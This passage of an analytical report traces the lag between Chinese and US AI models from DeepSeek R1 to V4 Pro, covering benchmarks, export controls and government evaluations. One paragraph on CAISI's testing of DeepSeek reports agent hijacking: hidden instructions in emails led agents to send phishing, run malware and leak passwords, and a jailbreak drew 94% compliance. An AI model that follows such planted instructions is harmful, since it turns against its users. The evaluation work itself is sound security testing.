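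R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong US high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% when taking its most common answer over repeated attempts. Its answers also became much longer. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent as the model increasingly went back over its own work, which nobody had shown it how to do. Part of the late improvement came from DeepSeek doubling the maximum answer length after step 8,200, when both scores and answer lengths jumped.

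Reinforcement learning started from V3, which had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including many worked solutions. DeepSeek's interpretation is that this let the base model produce plausible attempts from which reinforcement learning could select. The method also depends on a reliable checker, which exists for calculations and programs but not for essays.

R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese, and its reasoning was hard to read. To make R1, DeepSeek first trained V3 on a few thousand readable examples of reasoning and then repeated the reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for staying in one language. It used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 correct solutions, added 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other general tasks, and trained V3 on the whole set. DeepSeek then ran a last round of reinforcement learning for reasoning and general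 helpfulness.

These extra stages mostly improved R1's answers to general requests. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to such requests, R1 scored 88%, up from 25% for R1-Zero. R1 scored only two points higher than R1-Zero on AIME, and four points lower on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

The January version of the paper omitted the amount of compute used to train R1. Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek had left the figure out deliberately because it would have shown that the company had more chips than it admitted. A revised version, later published in *Nature*, gives 147,000 H800 hours, or $294,000 at the same $2 an hour. That is about 5% of the hours used for V3, and DeepSeek used only 512 chips at a time. The figure excludes V3 itself and the trial runs on a smaller model. If it is right, Amodei correctly guessed that producing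 R1 from V3 had been "very cheap", and DeepSeek was not concealing a huge cluster by omitting the figure.

### R1 against o1

The table gives DeepSeek's own results on nine of the benchmarks. All figures are percentages except the Codeforces figure, which is a rating like those used in chess.

| Benchmark | Subject | V3 | o1-mini | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 39.2 | 63.6 | 79.2 | 79.8 |
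| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 90.2 | 90.0 | 96.4 | 97.3 |
| Codeforces | Competitive programming | 1,134 | 1,820 | 2,061 | 2,029 |
| LiveCodeBench | Competitive programming | 36.2 | 53.8 | 63.4 | 65.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | 42.0 | 41.6 | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| Aider-Polyglot | Editing code in several languages | 49.6 | 32.9 | 61.7 | 53.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 59.1 | 60.0 | 75.7 | 71.5 |
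| MMLU | General knowledge | 88.5 | 85.2 | 91.8 | 90.8 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 24.9 | 7.0 | 47.0 | 30.1 |

DeepSeek published scores for R1 and o1 on ten benchmarks, and each model led on five. R1 led by at most 2.5 points, while o1 had two large leads, of 8 points on Aider-Polyglot and 17 on SimpleQA. This pattern fits R1's training method, because R1 caught up where a program could check the answers in training and stayed behind where the test mainly required remembering facts.

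The scores warrant caution for two reasons. R1 and o1 may not have been tested under the same conditions, because DeepSeek had trouble reaching o1 from mainland China and took its scores from OpenAI's publications. Some test questions may also have been in the training data, since V3's data ran to July 2024, several months after the AIME 2024 competition. DeepSeek deleted any text that shared a run of ten words or symbols with a test question, including about six million texts in mathematics alone, but it acknowledged that this misses paraphrases. A Chinese mathematics olympiad held after July 2024 is a cleaner test. R1 scored 78.8% on it, compared with 43.2% for V3 and 67.6% for o1-mini, so reasoning did improve performance.

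Users also rated R1 highly. On Chatbot Arena, where people compare anonymous answers and vote for the better one, R1 tied for first with o1 and an experimental Google model on 24 January 2025 in the ranking that corrects for length and formatting.

o1 was not the best model OpenAI had by then. The company had already announced much higher scores for its successor, o3, which it released in April 2025. Google had brought out a cheap reasoning model of its own, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a month before R1. Patel and colleagues considered it comparable to R1 and noted that it got none of the attention.

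### Small models trained on R1's answers

DeepSeek also used the 800,000 examples from R1's training for distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It trained six open-weight models on the examples for two or three passes each, without reinforcement learning. Four of the models were from Alibaba's Qwen family and two were from Meta's Llama family, and they ranged from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

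Each of the smaller models DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs reasoned better than the ordinary chat version of the same model. The smallest could run on a laptop and solved 28.9% of the AIME problems, while GPT-4o, a far larger model without this kind of training, solved 9.3%. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 72.6%, not far below R1.

DeepSeek also trained the same 32-billion-parameter model with R1-Zero's reinforcement learning method, in which it had to learn to reason by trial and error, but it scored only 47.0%. For a model of that size, training on a stronger model's answers took less compute and worked better than repeating the stronger model's training. Reinforcement learning had worked much better on V3, which was about twenty times as large, so a lab that wants to distil still needs someone to have trained a large model first.

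The experiment led people to ask whether DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models in the same way. Patel and colleagues believed that some of DeepSeek's data came from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek wrote that it trained the V3 base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3 may have learned from them indirectly. It denied deliberately adding such material in the final phase of that training. R1's reasoning is harder to explain as a copy of o1's, because OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning. Amodei took no position on the reports of distillation.

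### How far behind R1 was

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, on 12 September 2024. R1 came out 130 days later, a lag of 4.3 months. DeepSeek compared R1 with a later version of o1, which OpenAI released on 17 December 2024. Measured from that release, the lag was 34 days, or 1.1 months.

The four-month figure is roughly the time DeepSeek needed to produce a strong model of its own after the first public sign that the approach worked, and the true time could be shorter if it had already been working on the idea. The one-month figure is how long R1 took to roughly match o1 in mathematics and programming after o1's release.

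The lag was longer over a wider range of subjects. On Epoch's index, R1 matched only o1-mini, which came out on the same day as o1-preview. No Chinese model reached o1's level until DeepSeek updated R1 on 28 May 2025, 5.3 months after o1. People who said in January that China was a month behind were therefore right about competition problems, but not about the models' overall capability.

V3 was further behind than R1. Amodei called V3 close to US models that were 7 to 10 months older. He was counting from training dates, which were November and December 2024 for V3 and roughly January to April 2024 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch's later data use release dates and put V3 about 6.2 months behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The estimates differ mostly because Anthropic released its model months after training it.

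Amodei gave the same explanation as Patel and colleagues for why R1 was so much closer to the frontier than V3. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was new, so every company was still spending little on it, and a small amount of compute brought large gains. Amodei called this a temporary "crossover point", at which several companies could make good reasoning models if they had a strong base model. Both expected the gap to widen again once the leaders began spending hundreds of millions of dollars on reinforcement learning.

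### The market reaction

V3 had attracted little attention outside the industry. R1 came with a free app, which overtook ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's App Store by 27 January 2025. Unlike ChatGPT with o1, the app showed users the model's reasoning, and Amodei thought this was one of the main reasons for its popularity.

That Monday, investors sold technology shares around the world. Nvidia fell just under 17% and lost $593 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company on Wall Street, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*. The Nasdaq fell 3.1%. Fortune (2025) reported falls of over 19% at the chip designer Broadcom, more than 15% at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, and almost 8% at ASML, which supplies TSMC's machines.

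Investors worried that if a good model cost $6 million, the world would need far fewer chips. Amodei called the reaction "baffling", because AI companies had always used their efficiency gains to train better models rather than to buy less hardware. Patel and colleagues pointed out that H100 rental prices were rising at the time. Nvidia's later results support them, with quarterly revenue reaching $96 billion by July 2026.

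### Whether the controls had failed

Some people argued that the controls had failed. The United States had tried for more than two years to keep China from building advanced AI, yet DeepSeek had just come within months of the best US models using chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with the rules. Some added that the controls had backfired, because the chip shortage had forced DeepSeek to invent methods that reduced the need for chips.

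DeepSeek's technical report only weakly supports the idea that the shortage produced the methods. Running a small part of the model at a time, compressing its memory and using 8-bit numbers save money on any chip, and US companies had the same reasons to want them. The work on slow links was not clearly a response to the H800 either, because the slowest links in DeepSeek's cluster ran between servers, at 50 gigabytes per second per chip, a speed also common for H100 servers. The US export rule had slowed the links inside each server, which probably encouraged DeepSeek to avoid splitting calculations across chips, but much of the rest would have been worth doing without any controls. Amodei also denied that the controls were the main cause of DeepSeek's innovations.

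He argued instead that the controls had not yet had time to work. DeepSeek could have bought its H800s legally before the US banned their export to China in October 2023, and it could still buy H20s. Patel and colleagues agreed, calling the delay in the controls "the key" to DeepSeek's large cluster. They thought DeepSeek had about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, with many more H20s on order. H100s had never been legal to export to China, so if DeepSeek had any there, someone must have smuggled them in. Nvidia said DeepSeek's work complied fully with the export rules.

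Amodei's argument also depended on scale. He thought the controls could stop China from buying millions of chips for tens of billions of dollars, which is what he expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to require in 2026 or 2027. He didn't think they were designed to stop it from getting a few tens of thousands. He reasoned that a country could hide a billion dollars' worth of chips, but could hardly hide ten or a hundred billion dollars' worth. On this view, V3 was too small to test the policy. DeepSeek could have obtained the 2,048 chips in V3's cluster even if the controls had cut the company's supply by nine-tenths.

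He concluded that the United States should tighten the rules and ban the H20 too. Anthropic stood to gain from weaker Chinese competition, but the argument about timing doesn't depend on trusting him, because the dates of the rules are public and DeepSeek said it had used the H800.

Later evidence weakened the claim that the controls had failed outright. The lag, measured when each new Chinese record was released, grew from 4.3 months for R1 to 7.6 months for Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, much as Amodei and Patel and colleagues had predicted. The efficient methods were also public, so US companies could use them with many more chips. But the people who called the controls a failure were right that the controls would not give the US a lead of years. The lag has stayed below eight months at every new Chinese record since R1.

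The claim that the controls had not yet constrained Chinese labs has held up better for that winter's models than as a forecast. The revised R1 paper mentions H800s for the main training and A100s for earlier experiments, both of which Chinese companies could buy legally before the rules covered them. The widening lag in 2025 also fits the idea that older chip stocks were becoming less useful. But by July 2026, Kimi K3 had brought the lag back down to 5.3 months, which is hard to reconcile with controls that constrain labs more each year. Amodei's forecast was for controls that were well enforced and whose loopholes were closed quickly, and the government did not follow that course. It restricted the H20 in April 2025 and reversed itself within months, and Chinese companies could still legally rent advanced chips abroad.

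## February to December 2025: Qwen, Kimi and the reversals over Nvidia's H20 and H200

DeepSeek was China's clear leader at the start of 2025. By December, Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek had models within one point of each other on Epoch's index, and Z.ai had released open-weight models that took about as much compute to train as theirs. None caught up with the US leaders, who improved faster in the second half of the year. During 2025 the US government stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 in China, allowed them again, and then approved a much stronger chip, the H200.

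### From one strong lab to several

In May 2025 the threat intelligence company Recorded Future listed nine Chinese companies with noteworthy frontier models, including Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and ByteDance. Its report *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) also named four "new AI tigers" founded by teachers or graduates of Tsinghua University in Beijing, including Moonshot and Zhipu (Z.ai). Using Elo ratings, which rank models by head-to-head comparisons, the company estimated that China was three to six months behind the US. It judged that the gap was shrinking.

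The table lists the main Chinese releases of the following months, with scores and compute estimates from Epoch AI. Compute is in trillion trillion operations, and the Qwen3-Max figure is speculative.

| Model | Developer | Released (2025) | Parameters in billions (active per token) | Weights | Training compute | ECI (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | 29 Apr | 235 (22) | Open | 4.8 | 139.4 (134–141) |
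| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | 11 Jul | 1,000 (32) | Open, some limits on use | 3.0 | 140.4 (137–142) |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | Alibaba | 25 Jul | 235 (22) | Open | 4.8 | 145.3 (142–148) |
| GLM-4.5 | Z.ai | 28 Jul | 355 (32) | Open | 4.4 | No score |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek | 21 Aug | 671 (37) | Open | 3.6 | 138.5 (135–143) |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | 5 Sep | about 1,000 | Closed | 15 | 145.3 (140–153) |
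| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | DeepSeek | 29 Sep | 671 (37) | Open | 3.8 | 144.7 (141–149) |
| GLM-4.6 | Z.ai | 30 Sep | 355 (32) | Open | 4.4 | No score |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | 6 Nov | 1,000 (32) | Open, some limits on use | 4.2 | 145.1 (143–147) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | 1 Dec | 671 (37) | Open | No estimate | 144.6 (141–147) |

DeepSeek's openness helped the other labs. Moonshot based Kimi K2 closely on the published design of DeepSeek-V3, with more experts, and the R1 paper had already described how to turn such a model into a reasoning model. Kimi K2 did not produce long reasoning before answering. Its score in the table is based on data from a September update. In an earlier edition of Epoch's index, the July version scored 134.8, well below the version of R1 that DeepSeek had released in May. Moonshot then created K2 Thinking by training K2 to reason and to use tools such as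 web search.

Epoch has no score for either GLM model, presumably because it had too few usable test results, so their rank is uncertain. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 set a record for Chinese models on the index the following April.

The Chinese companies made these gains with very little extra training compute. DeepSeek used about 3.4 trillion trillion operations to train V3 in 2024. K2 Thinking took 4.2 trillion trillion, less than a quarter of Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, which was by then more than two years old. Epoch's estimate for GPT-5, also speculative, is 66 trillion trillion. Qwen3-Max was the only Chinese model in the table that used much more compute, and Alibaba kept its weights private. It scored the same as Alibaba's much smaller Qwen3-235B Thinking, but Epoch's range for Qwen3-Max is too wide to show whether the extra compute helped.

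Five of the ten models, released by three companies between July and December, scored between 144.6 and 145.3. In this data, more Chinese companies reached the same level but none got beyond it. When Alibaba released Qwen3-235B Thinking, the best US model was xAI's Grok 4, about 2 points ahead. By late November the best US model was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, nearly 9 points ahead. Recorded Future's view that the lag was shrinking therefore did not hold for the rest of the year.

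Some of this plateau may come from imprecise measurement. The ranges in the table overlap heavily, and the September 2026 edition of the index counts K2 Thinking as a new Chinese record, though still nearly seven months behind the US frontier.

### CAISI's test of DeepSeek, September 2025

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to test frontier models from China and publish the results. On 30 September 2025 CAISI released its first evaluation, which covered three DeepSeek models (the original R1, the May version of R1, and V3.1) and four US ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and open-weight gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some that CAISI had built with universities and other agencies. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran the model weights on its own machines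 instead of using the developers' online services. The DeepSeek results therefore describe the published models without any filters in the company's app.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best US model beat V3.1, the best of the DeepSeek models, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the best US model solved over 20% more tasks. CAISI also disputed DeepSeek's reputation for being cheap, finding that one US model performed about as well as V3.1 across 13 benchmarks and cost 35% less to use on average. That comparison concerns what users pay, so it has no bearing on DeepSeek's figures for training costs.

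CAISI's other findings were about security. In *agent hijacking*, an attacker hides instructions in material, such as an email, that a model reads while doing a job for someone else. Agents built on the May version of R1, which CAISI considered the most secure DeepSeek model, were on average 12 times as likely as the US frontier models to follow such instructions. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' passwords. When CAISI used a common *jailbreak*, wording designed to get around a model's refusals, the same model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. Chinese developers could therefore be months behind in capability and still release models that are easier to misuse, especially since nobody can recall open weights.

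Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". His department contains both CAISI and BIS, so it was judging an industry that its own export rules were meant to hold back. The timing of the comparison was still fair, because GPT-5 and V3.1 came out two weeks apart. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* notes that CAISI did not test DeepSeek's new V3.2, but DeepSeek had released the experimental version of that model only the day before CAISI published its results.

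### CAISI's test of Kimi K2 Thinking

CAISI evaluated K2 Thinking in November 2025 and published the results on 12 December. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* gives scores on eight benchmarks for K2 Thinking and for most of the models in the first evaluation. All scores are percentages of tasks solved.

| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | K2 Thinking | V3.1 | R1 (Jan) |
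|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | Exploiting known software flaws | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 50.5 | 36.7 | 26.7 |
| Cybench | Hacking competitions | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 16.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 56.2 | 54.8 | 25.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 87.5 |
| MMMLU | General knowledge in many languages | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 83.2 | 82.2 | 82.7 |
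| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 83.8 | 79.3 | 72.6 |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 93.1 | 86.2 | 75.0 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 84.3 | 77.6 | 58.3 |

CAISI concluded that K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it came out, but that it was behind the leading US models and only a modest improvement on V3.1. On these eight tests it scored about 4 points more than V3.1 on average, with most of the gain in CVE-Bench and mathematics. However, the published capability scores compare K2 Thinking only with DeepSeek's models. They omit Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Thinking, which Epoch rated level with K2 Thinking, so they aren't enough to establish that K2 Thinking was China's best model.

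The size of the gap varied by subject. K2 Thinking was within a point of the best US model on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, and slightly ahead on one of the mathematics tests. It was 10 points behind in software engineering, and 16 and 34 points behind on the two hacking tests. CAISI did not convert the scores into months, but the release dates allow a rough estimate. Opus 4 came out five and a half months before K2 Thinking and still did better on all three hacking and software tests, so the lag in those subjects was more than five and a half months. K2 Thinking did better than Opus 4 in science and mathematics.

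Those three tests are also the ones where the model works as an *agent*, taking many steps with tools, and where the result depends most on the tester's set-up. DeepSeek had reported that R1 solved 49.2% of SWE-bench Verified, but CAISI measured 25.4%. On GPQA, where the model just answers a question, the two figures differed by only a point. R1 came out before Chinese labs had put much effort into agents, and it probably performed poorly in CAISI's set-up. V3.1 and K2 Thinking more than doubled R1's score in that set-up, which suggests that Chinese developers spent much of 2025 learning to build agents. The agent tasks are more relevant to concerns about loss of control, since hacking and writing software unaided are among the abilities that would make a system dangerous.

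The United States was less secure in open-weight models. K2 Thinking beat gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model from August, on seven of the eight tests, and V3.1 had already beaten gpt-oss on six. But good scores did not guarantee that people would use a model. A month after release, K2 Thinking had a tenth as many downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, as R1 did at the same point, and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss.

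CAISI also found that K2 Thinking repeated Chinese Communist Party talking points about 26% of the time in Chinese but only 7% in English. The difference shows that a Chinese company could meet its government's demands and still sell a largely uncensored model abroad, though it has no direct bearing on the lag.

### Three months behind, or eight

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the most capable models by an average of 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3). The average gap was 7 points (interval 0 to 14), roughly the distance from o3 to GPT-5. The 3.5-month lag is about half the seven-month average Epoch found for Chinese models, even though nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight.

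Part of the difference comes from Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B, which was released in July 2024 and rated about level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini that September. No Chinese model had caught up with the best closed model by then.

The two averages also count time differently. The one for China covers every day, including the waits between Chinese records. For open-weight models, Epoch measured how long they took to reach each level of capability, which leaves out some of the waiting. Epoch also treated a model as having caught up if the difference in scores was not statistically significant. Most scores had ranges of several points around them, so this rule made catching up easier. The three-month figure is therefore a poor guide to how far behind Chinese labs were.

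Epoch warned that the gap in October looked larger than it was, because it had not yet scored several new open-weight models and the best one it had scored was R1 from May. It expected gpt-oss and a model from the Chinese company MiniMax to score higher than it. In the next edition, gpt-oss scored 2 points lower than the May R1, but Qwen3-235B Thinking, which had also lacked a score in October, scored 3.5 points higher.

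Chinese models lagged further behind on research-level mathematics than on the competition problems in CAISI's tests. Epoch's FrontierMath has 300 hard problems in its first three tiers and another 50 exceptionally difficult ones in Tier 4. According to Our World in Data, models may use Python and score only for a correct final answer. Only 12 of the problems are public, so developers can't easily train for the test. When Epoch tested open-weight Chinese models around the end of 2025, their best scores on the first three tiers were about seven months behind the frontier. On Tier 4, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved one problem and the other Chinese models solved none, while Gemini 3 Pro solved 19%.

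OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of the problems, which might help its own models but can't explain the result for Google's Gemini. The more likely reason for the longer lag is that the competition tests had become too easy to separate good models. GPT-5 and K2 Thinking both scored above 90% on SMT 2025, leaving little room for a gap.

METR's measure also showed a long lag. According to a reader's comment on the LessWrong post *How far behind are open models*, METR found that Moonshot's K2 Thinking, released in November, succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a person 58 minutes and 80% of the time on 15-minute tasks. That was on a par with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released more than eight months earlier. METR's tasks are mostly long pieces of software work, so this result fits the pattern in CAISI's scores.

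DeepSeek, by contrast, claimed "GPT-5 level performance" when it released V3.2 on 1 December, in a statement that *DeepSeek v3.2 Is Okay And Cheap But Slow* reproduces. It said that a second version, V3.2-Speciale, rivalled Gemini 3 Pro and had reached gold-medal standard on problems from the 2025 international olympiads in mathematics and informatics. Speciale used more tokens and could not use tools.

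Epoch scored V3.2 more than 5 points below GPT-5, whose score is outside V3.2's range of uncertainty. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought V3.2 was strongest in mathematics but not at the frontier, and that it did worse in practice than its benchmarks implied. When he asked readers about their experiences with it, he got almost no replies. This is only anecdotal evidence, but the response to R1 in January had been very different.

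### The H20 ban and its reversal

The US government told Nvidia on 9 April 2025 that it would need a licence to sell the H20 in China, and Nvidia announced this six days later. The company had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter, and took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use.

The requirement came too late to affect Qwen3, which Alibaba released two weeks after the announcement. Chinese companies also kept the H20s they had already bought. Moonshot reported that it had trained Kimi K2 on the older H800s, so the requirement probably had little effect on that model either.

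A shortage of H20s could have hurt reinforcement learning, because a model in that kind of training spends most of its time generating attempted answers, a task the H20 does well. It could also have limited how many users a company could serve and how many experiments it could run. These effects would have appeared in the reasoning models of the autumn, when the Chinese lag was growing. But US companies were also spending far more on reinforcement learning by then, which could have widened the gap without any H20 ban, so the timing is weak evidence that the ban worked.

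The ban lasted about three months. On 14 July Nvidia said the government had assured it that licences would follow, and on 11 August President Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the US government 15% of their revenue from these chips in China. The government had justified the controls on national security grounds since 2022, and it would now earn money from each sale it allowed.

Beijing then began to discourage Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's chips. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July over alleged security flaws in the H20, and in August officials pressed companies to explain why they needed it instead of a Chinese chip. In September the regulator reportedly told the largest technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. Nvidia's H20 sales were only about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October.

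With sales that low, the reversal can hardly have helped any Chinese model released in 2025. Beijing's pressure applied to new purchases, not existing data centres, so it could not affect models already trained, but it reduced the number of chips available for 2026 models. From the autumn of 2025, the shortage of legal Nvidia chips in China was therefore partly China's own choice, which makes the later record harder to use as a test of US controls.

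### The H200

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% of the revenue going to the US government. BIS changed its licensing rules to match in January 2026.

Approving the H200 was a much larger concession than approving the H20. The H200 has the same processor as the H100, with more and faster memory. Its processing performance is over six times that of the H20, and a company could train a frontier model on H200s. But Chinese labs had released all their models in the first table before the approval, and the chips would still have to arrive.

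Few H200s reached China. By May 2026 the government had cleared about ten Chinese buyers, but none had received a delivery. On 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Quaggin reported from the same hearing that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (*US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026).

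Kessler had reason to play down the numbers to Congress, since his own office had approved the sales. If he was right, legally exported H200s contributed almost nothing to Chinese models up to and including Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced two days later. His testimony did not cover smuggled chips or the advanced chips Chinese companies were renting abroad. Large deliveries after July 2026 could still affect later models.

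## January to June 2026: DeepSeek V4 Pro and the dispute over how big the gap is

The Chinese plateau of late 2025 ended in January, when Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 set a new Chinese record on Epoch's index. By 20 April, Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot had each beaten that record. DeepSeek had built all its 2025 models on V3, and on 24 April it released a preview of V4.

Estimates of the gap that spring varied widely. CAISI put V4 about eight months behind the frontier, while DeepSeek put it at three to six. Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed by four months. Stanford University and Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm for investors, expressed the gap as a percentage, and by May both figures were below 10%.

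### DeepSeek V4 Pro

V4 came in two sizes, Pro and Flash. Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token, while Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, DeepSeek trained Pro on 33 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as V3. The rule Epoch applied to V3 gives about 9.7 trillion trillion operations for Pro's training. This is three times the figure for V3 but about a seventh of Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-5, a model that was already eight months old.

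The main change from V3 was in how the model refers back to earlier text. An ordinary language model compares each new token with every earlier one, so long texts require a lot of computation. Most of V4's layers alternate between two methods that require less. One merges the stored data for every four tokens into a single entry and reads only the 1,024 entries that look most relevant. The other merges every 128 tokens into one entry and reads all the entries. For a text of a million tokens, the first method chooses its 1,024 entries from 250,000, and the second reads about 7,800. Both also keep the latest 128 tokens uncompressed to preserve the details of the most recent text.

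With a million tokens of context, V4 Pro needs 27% as much computation per token as DeepSeek-V3.2 and 10% as much memory for earlier text. Agents benefit most because they build up a long record of their actions. The savings also let a company with few chips serve more users.

DeepSeek also changed the last stage of training. It trained more than ten specialist models in fields such as mathematics, coding and agent work, using the same reinforcement learning method as for R1. It then merged them by *on-policy distillation*, in which the final model writes its own answers and learns to match the probabilities that the relevant specialist assigns to each possible next token. The specialists were DeepSeek's own models, so this doesn't show whether the company also copied US ones.

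V4 Pro was cheap at launch, when DeepSeek charged $3.48 (24 yuan) per million output tokens. Baptista (2026) reported for Reuters that Pro cost up to 12 times as much as Flash, which DeepSeek blamed on "constraints in high-end compute capacity". The company expected Pro's price to fall sharply once Huawei's Ascend 950 systems became widely available in the second half of the year. In May it made a promotional 75% discount permanent, which set the output price at 6 yuan per million tokens, according to Digital Pakistan, citing Reuters.

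The permanent price cut lasted less than three months. DeepSeek released the official version of V4 Pro on 13 August and raised the price of output to 27 yuan during Beijing working hours and 13.5 yuan at other times, according to Caixin Global's *DeepSeek launches V4-Pro and raises API prices by as much as 1,100%* (2026). Charging double at busy times is consistent with having too few chips to meet demand, but DeepSeek may simply have found that customers would pay more.

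### Which chips DeepSeek used

The V4 report omits the number of chips and the hours they ran, both of which DeepSeek had listed in its V3 report. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on Nvidia chips, but when the V4 preview came out, the company did not say whether it had done the same for V4.

US officials believed that DeepSeek had used banned Nvidia chips. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relayed a claim that smugglers had supplied DeepSeek with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100 and H200. The smugglers reportedly installed the chips in data centres in countries where Nvidia could sell them, waited for the inspection, then removed them and shipped them to China. In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official said that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells, probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia,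 according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026).

The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. The official also expected the model to appear within about a week, but V4 took two months. The claim was presumably about V4, then, but may not have covered all of its training. The two news stories could also rest on the same intelligence, in which case they don't confirm each other.

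The same official thought that DeepSeek would hide the signs of American chips and claim to have used Huawei's, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia*. On the day of the preview, Huawei claimed a small role, saying its chips had done part of the training of Flash, the smaller model. Fortune (2026) wrote more broadly of DeepSeek's ability to "train and run its model on Huawei chips". The South China Morning Post was more careful, describing Huawei's support as help with running the finished model and noting that leading Chinese models still relied on US chips for training.

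DeepSeek had clearly prepared V4 for both Nvidia and Huawei hardware. It gave Huawei early access that it denied to US chipmakers, and it tested its software for moving data between chips on both companies' systems. The software overlaps communication with calculation so closely that, by DeepSeek's account, faster links would soon stop helping. This let DeepSeek drop V3's limit of four servers per token.

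DeepSeek probably trained V4 Pro mainly on Nvidia chips and ran it on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. If some of the Nvidia chips were smuggled Blackwells, V4 Pro's lag reflects the effect of poorly enforced controls, and a well-enforced ban might have produced a longer lag. How far Huawei's chips can replace Nvidia's may become clearer in the last months of 2026.

### CAISI's evaluation

CAISI (2026) published its evaluation of V4 Pro on 1 May, a week after the preview. It used nine benchmarks in five fields. Two of them, PortBench and the "semi-private" set of ARC-AGI-2, had questions that were not public, so developers could not have trained on them. In PortBench, which CAISI built, the model has to rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language. ARC-AGI-2 is a test of abstract reasoning from the ARC Prize Foundation. CAISI also built CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285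 difficult hacking challenges from a platform at Arizona State University.

Scores are percentages except in the last row. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the day before V4. GPT-5.4 mini is a small, cheap OpenAI model.

| Field | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
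| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 74 | 73 |
| Software engineering | PortBench (private) | 78 | 60 | 44 | 41 |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| Natural sciences | GPQA Diamond | 96 | 91 | 90 | 87 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 79 | 63 | 46 | No score |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100 | 92 | 97 | 90 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 96 | 93 |
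| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 96 | 92 |
| | Overall score (Elo) | 1,260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 800 ± 28 | 749 ± 46 |

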